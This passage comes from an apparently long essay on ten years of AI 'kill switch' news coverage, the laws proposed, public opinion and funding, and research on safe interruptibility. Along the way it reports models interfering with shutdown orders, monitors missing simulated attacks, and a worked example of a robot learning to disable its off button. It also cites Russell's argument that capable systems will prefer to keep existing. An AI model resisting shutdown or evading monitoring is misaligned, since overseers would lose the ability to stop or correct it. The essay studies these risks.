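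Two more bills followed in Washington that month, according to *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, named his bill the AI Emergency Button Act. Orseau and Armstrong's abstract had used the phrase "big red button" ten years earlier.

#### London

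In early September, members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, also called for a kill switch, meaning an emergency legal power for the state. They described it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) included one response, that British firms also needed to depend less on foreign technology.

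On 11 September, the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, quoted the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". Ministers argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a sensible objection to a national ban, but it has no bearing on whether a company can stop its own model.

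Some headlines were again imprecise. Monitor's was *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* ("British parliament rejects AI off switch"), though its article correctly explained that parliament had yet to vote and that only the government had declared its opposition. TechRadar had told readers in 2016 not to panic because Google was building a kill switch. It covered the refusal in Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

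### What the term now covers

By late 2026, people were using "kill switch" for at least six different measures.

| Measure | Who would use it | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a job | The AI company | The output of one run, such as a training run |
| Cutting power or the network connection | Whoever runs the data centre | Every model on those servers |
| Revoking an agent's credentials | A business that uses AI agents | The agent's access to the systems it needs |
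| Licences or signals built into chips (proposed) | Whoever issues them | The chips that the models run on |
| A legal stop order (proposed in the US) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A company's service, for some users or for all |
| Blocking access in one country (rejected in the UK) | The government | Use of the model within that country |

According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's monitoring software alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company aims to make shutdowns fully automatic when a problem is severe.

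Axios also describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs, either for a single request or for a company's entire account. The chip proposal dates from 2024, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested chips that would not run without a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg, who runs a research centre for safe AI at Berkeley, told Hall about a similar idea, in which each chip stops working unless an approved message arrives every minute.

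Specialists disagree about how hard it would be to shut AI down. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thought stopping AI globally would be almost impossible. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that the metaphor of a single switch is misleading because so many connected technologies are involved. Vermeer added that companies have little incentive to use a switch even if they have one, because shutting down a product loses them money and customers.

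A switch also helps only if someone notices the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

### Being able to stop a machine, and a machine that lets you

All six measures concern people's ability to stop a system. In the 2016 and 2017 papers, researchers assumed people had that ability and studied how to remove a machine's reason to interfere with it. Biyani and colleagues list safe interruptibility and the off-switch game among attempts to remove or counteract the incentive to avoid shutdown. They test whether a model stops when asked, though people can cut a model's power without its agreement.

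The rule about *pV* and *c* shows how the two kinds of work fit together. Cutting power from outside, or blocking credentials that the agent can't restore, raises *c*, the difficulty of resisting, until resistance is hopeless. Research on incentives addresses *pV* instead. Orseau and Armstrong's agent acts as though *p* were zero, and the robot in the off-switch game leaves the switch alone because it expects its owner to make a better decision. Such machines would be safe to switch off even if resisting were easy.

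For a model that runs only on its developer's own computers, the first approach may be enough for now. None of the models in Palisade's tests could have stopped someone unplugging the server. But the approach depends on people staying better at defending the switch than the machine is at getting around it, and no law can guarantee that. For example, if a model has interfered with a shutdown order, the remedy in the AI Kill Switch Act is to order the company to shut it down. That works only if the company has a means of doing so that the model can't reach. The bill doesn't require a company to show that its model will not resist.

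The old headline term "kill switch" hides this difference, although it is more accurate than it was. In 2016 it described a device that nobody was building, whereas companies can now stop a job or cut off an agent. But some people offer a kill switch as the answer to systems that resist being stopped, and that resistance could make the switch fail. When Lieu introduced his bill, he warned that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention" and said that they must therefore have kill switches, according to MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Moran introduce AI 'kill switch' bill*. Trump made the same leap when he said that people would "always have something to stop them", in a remark that Axios quoted.

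Comparisons to films have returned too. Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), an opinion piece from November, compares today's models to HAL 9000, which the astronaut Dave Bowman managed to shut down. HAL is a better comparison than the Terminator because it learns that the crew plan to disconnect it and thinks the mission is too important to allow that. Bowman has a working way to turn HAL off, but HAL kills everyone else on board before he reaches it.

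## What the public learned and whether present harms lost attention

Film robots appear throughout ten years of headlines about switching AI off. But anyone who searches for kill switches will find such headlines, and most of what people read about AI in those years was about something else. Finding out how often readers saw takeover stories requires counting them in a large sample of ordinary news, which several research teams have done.

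### How common takeover stories were

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its outlook on AI from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it mentioned. One of the listed concerns was loss of control, for which the researchers gave Skynet as an example.

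Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Loss of control came up only 231 times, or fewer than three times per hundred paragraphs. Even that count may be too high, because the researchers counted a concern if just one worker marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But the share of the newspaper's AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI stories in 2010–2015. The link with science fiction had been strongest in the early 1990s.

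The kill switch stories can't have caused this rise, because the data stop in May 2016, just before MIRI announced Orseau and Armstrong's paper. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and used it to analyse Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, where they again found growing talk of loss of control.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) covers a period more relevant here, from January 2009 to September 2018. Its sample was 399 of the 2,485 articles found in five American newspapers. Business was the main topic of 35% and science and technology of 24%. A threat from AI was the main topic of only 34 articles, about one in twelve, and half of those also discussed benefits. Across the sample, 52.9% of articles mentioned at least one benefit and 47.6% at least one risk. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings,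 lost jobs and loss of privacy.

Chuan and colleagues also graded how specific each article was. Reporters wrote about misuse, job losses and privacy in more detail than about any of the benefits, but they were vague about runaway machines and threats to human existence. That fits the June 2016 stories, most of which named a frightening threat but left out the warehouse robot that would have explained the problem.

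Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the belief that negative coverage, with its pictures from *Terminator*, is to blame for public worry about AI. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and thought it might discourage scientists from talking to journalists. They ran Google's sentiment analysis program on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. This is weaker evidence than the hand-labelled studies because a sentiment program scores the emotional tone of the words, which Fast and Horvitz had pointed out is not the same as optimism about AI. For example, a cheerful article about a switch to stop Skynet might get a positive score.

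*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. The researchers criticised journalists for believing too much of what companies told them and rarely asking whether AI was the best solution to a problem. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

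### Famous headlines and favourable coverage

Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that several computer scientists have complained to him in private about relentlessly negative coverage and an obsession with "killer robots". He contrasts these complaints with a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

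Both can be right about what they saw. The New York Times published far more about AI after 2009 than before, and coverage in the five papers in the American sample rose further from 2016. If takeover stories remain a few per cent of a total that grows several times over, their number grows just as much. People also remember some articles more easily than others. A researcher may well forget thirty stories about product launches but remember one about her own field that ran with a picture of a metal skull.

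The kill switch stories are also hard to classify as negative. If an article reports that Google is building a device to keep everyone safe, a coder could reasonably file it under industry news and mark it optimistic, even though it is also a takeover story. None of these studies counted takeover stories separately. The nearest category, loss of control, does not show whether an article presents some research as the defence.

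Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) point out in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* that the New York Times is the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive studies. The June 2016 stories, however, ran mainly on sites such as HotHardware, TechRadar and Business Insider. Of the outlets whose stories about the interruptions paper appear in earlier sections, only the Washington Post is among Chuan's five newspapers, and any one article had about a one in six chance of being sampled. These counts are good evidence of what newspaper readers saw, but people who got their news from gadget sites probably saw more references to killer robots.

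### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC and BuzzFeed. They compared the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, with the six months after. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842.

A program labelled the sentences about AI by the kind of situation they describe. The word "warning", for example, indicates a situation in which someone warns about something. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the warning label became three times as common relative to other labels.

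Such labels also pick up sentences in which AI protects people from danger, so two researchers read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other, in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from practical worries such as fraud and abuse. But very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. Readers in 2023 were therefore much more likely than a year earlier to see AI described as dangerous with no specific explanation.

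Existential risks remained a small part of news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms in news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Existential risks, which included loss of control, appeared in 7.2% of these articles, or a little under 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers started with. These figures are approximate, since the researchers' checks found that GPT-4o had put about one harm in seven into a plainly wrong category.

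The generally cheerful tone of the older coverage may not have lasted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argued that after ChatGPT, dystopian depictions "far outweighed the utopian ones". That was commentary, but *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites a large study of global headlines in which most were neutral and negative ones outnumbered positive ones. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes reporting in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 as more critical than people had assumed.

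Critical coverage can also be about the harms that Crawford had wanted newspapers to write about, rather than a takeover. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compared 7,840 articles from liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning American outlets. It found that the liberal outlets were more hostile to AI and attributed the difference to their concern that AI magnifies social biases. Sentiment also became more negative after the death of George Floyd in 2020, which had made people more alert to such biases.

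### What people believed

Many people feared AI before anyone wrote about Google's kill switch. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 British Science Association survey in which about a third of people saw AI's rise as a danger to the human race. They interpret this survey and a 2016 American poll as showing more optimism than pessimism, along with growing fear of an existential threat. The growth is doubtful because they also say that nobody had yet repeated such polls over time.

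In 2017, the year of the stories about insecure robots and Facebook's bargaining bots, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about automation. According to a summary by Chuan and colleagues, people were more worried than enthusiastic about machines doing many human jobs. About 60% were reluctant to use technologies such as driverless cars, and 76% worried that robotics and AI would increase inequality. Pew asked about automation in everyday life, so these figures don't show whether the public ignored the takeover stories or how many people also feared an uprising.

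In a more direct comparison from June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked 4,800 Americans to rate AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and that immediate harm was more likely within ten years. They expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened. The researchers balanced the sample by sex and politics, but it may not be typical of the country because participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

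*The guarded engagement loop* cites a 2025 report in which only 39% of Americans were optimistic about AI. That figure could reflect fears about work, deepfakes, cheating at school or extinction, so it would be wrong to attribute it to Terminator imagery in the press.

These surveys also didn't measure whether people thought a machine might resist its off switch, or why they thought it would, which matters most for judging the kill switch stories. They measured how worried people were, so someone who had learned Russell's explanation (the machine has a task to finish) might give a pollster the same answer as someone who had learned HotHardware's (Skynet).

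### Whether one fear displaces another

Crawford had called worry about a machine takeover a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about such a threat distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

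Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read a set of five headlines with their opening lines, one set about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ only in subject. In the February experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much impact they would have, and in June they rated all three.

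The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines on the average rating. P is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted P upwards.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
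|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
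| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the lower seven figures are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had pushed present harms out of people's minds. In February the increase was too large to put down to chance. Reading about extinction seems, if anything, to make people a little more worried about everything AI does.

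The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which is the best evidence in the study for Crawford's side. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only after the adjustment. The June experiment was larger and had a better measure, because each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random, and the fall disappeared. The unadjusted P in June was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 on the ten-point scale is unlikely among the Americans in that experiment. Half the participants in May were British, unlike in June, so British readers may react differently, but I wouldn't put much weight on that without another experiment.

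In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that debate about distant dangers was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness" to current ones. The word "automatically" is apt, because participants read five headlines once and answered questions immediately, which is very different from seeing films and front pages for years. The headlines' New York Times style probably also removed the qualities that critics disliked in the kill switch stories. Ratings are also a weak test of displacement, because a person can rate both dangers highly, while ranking them requires a choice. Hoes and Gilardi did include rankings and report that present harms stayed the top priority, but the effect sizes in their article are all for ratings.

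### Editors' space and politicians' time

Readers can worry about two things at once, but editors have limited space and ministers have limited time, so attention could still be scarce for them even if Hoes and Gilardi are entirely right about readers.

There is some evidence from newspapers, and most of it suggests that discussion of threats did not displace discussion of present harms. In Chuan's sample, the share of articles that discussed ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018, or from about 10 articles to about 38. Discussion of threats also peaked that year. Discussion of vague threats and of specific ones such as fraud likewise grew together after ChatGPT. This doesn't rule out displacement, since discussion of ethics might have grown even faster without the competition, but it makes it unlikely that one simply replaced the other.

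Environmental risks, such as AI's use of energy and water, are one present harm that does look neglected. Allaham and colleagues found them in only 1.9% of articles that reported a harm, about a quarter of the share for existential risks. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about existential risk than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and less about the environment (0.7% against 2.4%). This pattern would appear if existential risk displaced environmental coverage, but also if right-leaning outlets were less interested in environmental stories in general.

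*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that when American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. But the right-leaning outlets also reported discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1% of their articles compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Their coverage of extinction had not displaced coverage of discrimination, although they often meant bias against conservatives, which was not Crawford's concern.

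Other critics still think editors are making a poor choice. Nielsen describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that stories about extinction in effect divert attention from discrimination, inequality and the environment. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested this might happen because Bostrom and Tegmark tell vivid stories. Those stories make a machine takeover "a very easy thing to talk about", whether or not it is the greatest risk, while an unfair mortgage algorithm takes a lot of explaining.

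Politicians discussed the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* says the subject reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in the months before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. A Nature editorial objected, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords likewise said apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It called those concerns exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe.

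None of this establishes what the politicians would have done without the fear of extinction. They might have held a summit on discrimination, or no summit at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, while leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, and to regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. To test that, someone would have to count hearings, bills and officials' working hours by subject over several years, and check whether work on present harms slowed when work on catastrophe increased.

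### What a study of the 2016–17 stories would need

No study found so far isolates how the kill switch, insecure robot and Facebook stories affected what people believed. Chuan and colleagues say they do not assume that coverage caused opinion. Hoes and Gilardi measured the causal effect of different headlines, seven or eight years later, on people who had already heard of ChatGPT.

Ordinary opinion polls would probably have missed the effect even if it was real. Suppose one adult in ten read a kill switch story, and it moved each of them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as much as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did in February 2024. The national average would move by 0.028 points. If answers typically vary by about one point from person to person, a pollster would need to survey about 20,000 people before the stories and another 20,000 after to have a good chance of detecting the change.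 AlphaGo's victory, three months before the first kill switch stories, could easily have shifted opinion by that much on its own.

A convincing study would therefore have to follow individual readers. It would need:

- answers from the same people before June 2016, soon after the stories, and again some months later;
- a record of which stories each person had read;
- similar people who had not read them, such as subscribers to local papers that didn't reprint the Washington Post's article when the Portland Press Herald did;
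- a question about why a machine might resist being switched off, with malice, a wish to live and an unfinished task among the possible answers.

The early answers survive only if a survey asked the right people at the time. But a researcher could still run an experiment with the original articles. One group would read Newsweek's story about saving the world, another the Washington Post's explanation of the warehouse robot, and a third something unrelated. A week later, all of them would answer the question about motives. People today have seen far more about AI than readers had in 2016, so the result would be only a rough guide to what the stories taught at the time. It would at least test whether a reader who starts with Skynet learns anything about the off-switch problem.

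## What funders and researchers took from the coverage

Funders often publish their reasons and researchers cite what they have read, so their motives are easier to trace than those of newspaper readers, who seldom record why they changed their minds. The two donors that matter most here are Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures.

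| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| July 2015 | The institute's first 37 research grants | About $6 million of Musk's gift, plus $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes the risks of AI a major priority | – |
| June 2016 | The kill switch stories | – |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy's grant for Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5.6 million |
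| January 2021 | Renewal of the Berkeley grant | $12.0 million |

### Musk's gift and the first grants

In January 2015, Musk took part in a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, according to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). He then donated $10 million on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted him giving the institute's open letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The donation was very large for the field. MIRI had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million.

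The most sensational headlines about Musk's gift appeared after he made it. A day later, The Christian Science Monitor published *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). The headline on Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* page described him as paying "to keep AI from going full Skynet". The institute welcomed the attention. Galef (2015) posted a list of the coverage, including the Monitor's, in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Earlier news stories are unlikely to have prompted the gift, since they focused on Musk's own "demon" remark from October 2014.

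Nearly 300 applicants then asked the institute for a total of about $100 million. It had planned to give out $6 million of Musk's money in this first round. Open Philanthropy thought the good proposals deserved more than that and added $1,186,000. It also added the money because Musk's gift had to go out in equal parts over three years, so any one-year or two-year project would have left some of it unspent.

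The 37 winning projects were very mixed:

- A joint research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, to study policy on AI, received about $1.5 million.
- Stuart Russell received about $340,000. His was one of several projects on machines that learn what people value.
- Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how people can keep meaningful control of AI weapons.
- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, a co-author of the corrigibility paper, won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests.
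- Other grants went to Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University, for systems that explain their decisions, and to Michael Webb at Stanford, for work on AI's economic effects.

Newspaper readers could easily have missed this variety. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) had a sober title and said the grant was expected to make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest of its kind in the world. But the Oxford Martin School, which included the institute, titled its news item *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. That item also said the whole $10 million was going to the 37 projects.

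### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a centre at Berkeley

On 29 August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy was giving the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center, with Russell in charge. The grant's history makes it unlikely that the kill switch stories played a part, even though they had appeared less than three months earlier.

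Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, had already explained in May why the organisation would give the subject more senior staff time than any other that year. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judged it by the three tests that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause:

1. **Importance.** He put the chance of AI that would change the world as much as farming or industry did at 10% or more within 20 years. He thought the effects would probably be good, but a serious accident or misuse could be a global catastrophe.
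2. **Neglect.** Few researchers with a background in machine learning were working on the risks, "despite recent media attention".
3. **Tractability.** This had long been his main doubt. He had come to think that researchers could already do useful work on problems such as a learning system that tampers with its own reward signal.

Karnofsky discussed press coverage mainly as a hazard. He believed that efforts to publicise the risks of AI had already contributed to inaccurate stories, and feared that such stories could lead to premature regulation or make AI researchers who opposed regulation hostile to the whole subject.

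Karnofsky's own change of mind had taken years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that he first encountered these ideas in 2007, through people connected with MIRI. He assumed that if so few experts endorsed them, the experts must have good objections. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI, and their colleagues seemed to have little interest in the ideas and no particular objection to them. The biggest shift came with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but Russell agreed with its central worry and the published criticisms seemed weak. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then convinced him that the strong objections he had been waiting for did not exist.

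By this account, most of the persuasion came from books, conversations and a conference. News may have helped indirectly, since Karnofsky also mentions the "positive attention" the book received, some of it from public figures. But after all the publicity, including the open letter and Musk's gift, he wondered whether the cause still needed his money. A funder who looks for neglected problems has a reason to give less when a subject becomes famous.

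Open Philanthropy also published its reasons for the Berkeley grant, and they do not include press coverage. It thought the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and would help establish the subject within computer science. Russell seemed more focused on these risks than any other mainstream academic of similar standing. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting his work with him several times before, and talks about a centre began after it made AI a priority. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year. Open Philanthropy gave the centre an even chance of both spending at least $2 million a year and having a reasonably good reputation after two years. The centre evidently did well enough for the funder to renew its support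 with a grant of $11,955,246, recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

Published reasons are not a complete record of motives. A foundation would not announce that a headline about Skynet had influenced it, and Berkeley's staff reviewed the page about their own grant before it went online. But Open Philanthropy had named AI as a priority in March 2015 and raised its commitment in May 2016, before anyone wrote that Google was building a kill switch, so those stories could not have prompted either decision. They might still have hurried the grant along or made it easier to defend, but nothing in either account suggests it.

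### The kill switch at the World Economic Forum

Policy and business readers could meet the story through the World Economic Forum, best known for its yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The Forum should have been hard to mislead, because it had published *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014. *Two mistakes* warned that a machine might wipe out humanity as a side effect of doing something else, not that one would "wake up" and want to kill people.

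Eighteen months later, Myers began the Forum's own kill switch article with the film *I, Robot*. He then set the research beside investment figures. Funding for AI start-ups had risen from $45 million in 2010 to a peak of $394 million in 2014, then fallen to $310 million in 2015. An investor would have come away thinking that a booming industry needed an emergency brake. Myers did go beyond his headline, reporting that a machine may learn to avoid interruptions and that the aim was to prevent this. But he then described a robot that doesn't learn to avoid anything. Built by the artist and roboticist Alexander Reben, it pricks some people's fingers and spares others.

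The World Economic Forum also republished Business Insider's story, under the headline "What if robots decide they want to take control?" Business Insider's own headline wrongly described Google as developing a button, and the Forum's moved the emphasis from that tool to robots taking control. The text beneath it correctly reports the findings on Q-learning and Sarsa.

The passage most useful to a regulator came near the end. DeepMind's founders had let Google buy the company on condition that it set up an ethics board, and Business Insider wrote that the board's membership and exact duties remained "a mystery". A minister could have asked Google about this right away, but the new headline didn't mention it.

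It is hard to say what any of these readers did with the story. The Forum allows others to republish its articles, so the two pieces may have been read well beyond its own site. The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 mentioned "kill switches", but engineers used that phrase for emergency stops long before DeepMind existed, so the shared wording is poor evidence that anyone at the Parliament had read Myers.

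### Specialists who read the theorem

Researchers who wanted to build on Orseau and Armstrong's work had to get past the headlines, and the Lausanne group did so in its first paragraph. El Mhamdi and colleagues cited three news stories about "Google's big red button" and called the description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". (Some of the same researchers brought up the Terminator in their university's press release that December.)

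They then found that the 2016 definition did not work for groups of agents. It compares an agent's policy with the best possible one, but when several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. They therefore set a weaker condition, that the change an agent makes to its table of estimates after each step may depend on the current estimates, the state and the actions taken, but not on θ, the chance that an interruption takes effect. For example, Bob's car may learn what happens when the car in front brakes, but what it learns must not depend on how often Adam takes over and brakes. Q-learning already meets this condition if every agent can see all the others' actions.

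The new definition also covers the danger of a malicious person operating the kill switch. Adam, for example, could time his braking to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. Newspaper reporters never considered this danger, and most who wrote about kill switches assumed that the operators could be trusted.

In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Brent Harrison of the University of Kentucky proposed a button that moves the robot into a simulation. When someone presses it, the real machine stops and a person can steer it to safety. Meanwhile, its software receives pictures and other signals from a virtual copy of its surroundings, where it carries on working and collecting reward. Since the robot never loses any reward, it never learns to avoid the button.

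Their test world shows how strong the incentive can be. The robot earns 10 points for each step in a blue cell and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walks around and sometimes presses a button, which sends the robot away from its work. Over 1,000 steps, a trained robot scores 9,967 without interruptions and 5,655 with them. Each step away from the blue cell lowers its score by 11 points, so a 20-step detour to disable the button would give up 220 points but could prevent a loss of more than 4,000. The robot could learn this without any concept of a button. It might lock a door by chance, keep the operator out, and score unusually well that day.

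Bringing the robot back is awkward because it may leave the simulation far from its work and lose reward on the way, which could teach it the lesson the designers wanted to avoid. Riedl and Harrison propose making a copy of the software that can't learn. This copy drives the real robot back to work while the original stays in the simulation. The original returns only when the copy reaches a state that gives the highest reward the robot has ever had.

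The simulation also has to match the real world very closely. The robot may learn to avoid the button if work is harder in the simulation, or try to get itself interrupted if work is easier there. Riedl and Harrison expected that robots would soon be unable to tell a rendered scene from a real one. That assumption looks less safe now that language models often recognise artificial tests.

The later method does trick the machine, as several newspapers had wrongly said of Orseau and Armstrong's, and its inventors named it after a film. They used the press's term "kill switch" alongside the 2016 paper's "big red button". Although they had read the paper and not just the headlines, they made mistakes in describing it. They wrote that Orseau and Armstrong had modified Q-learning, but it was Sarsa that needed changing, not Q-learning. They also wrote that designers must find the right schedule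 for θ by experiment, but the paper works out suitable schedules mathematically.

### What the wider field believed in 2016

Most AI researchers never worked on interruptions, and their views are known mainly from surveys. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent four groups of experts a questionnaire asking when they expected machines to match people at most jobs and what risks they saw (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the results represented the field and arranged his own survey.

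The survey had one question. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association for AI research sent it in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers honoured for long and significant work in the field. Respondents read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and chose when they thought "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

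Etzioni published this in September as evidence that experts did not see a threat. Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he could have used the same answers for the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They also objected to the step from "not soon" to "not a threat", since by that logic people should ignore climate change. Etzioni did not change his view but apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He was a little more hopeful about the press than they were, and thought a White House report on AI had calmed some of the worry that news stories had caused. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, called his reply constructive.

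A larger survey was running when the kill switch stories appeared. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not reveal the subject, to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions.

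Some participants read a summary of Russell's argument, in which he dismisses "spooky emergent consciousness" and then argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing in order to succeed at its task. They then answered three questions about the argument. Asked how hard the problem is, 42% said it was as hard as other problems in AI and 33% said it was harder. The table gives the answers to the other two questions.

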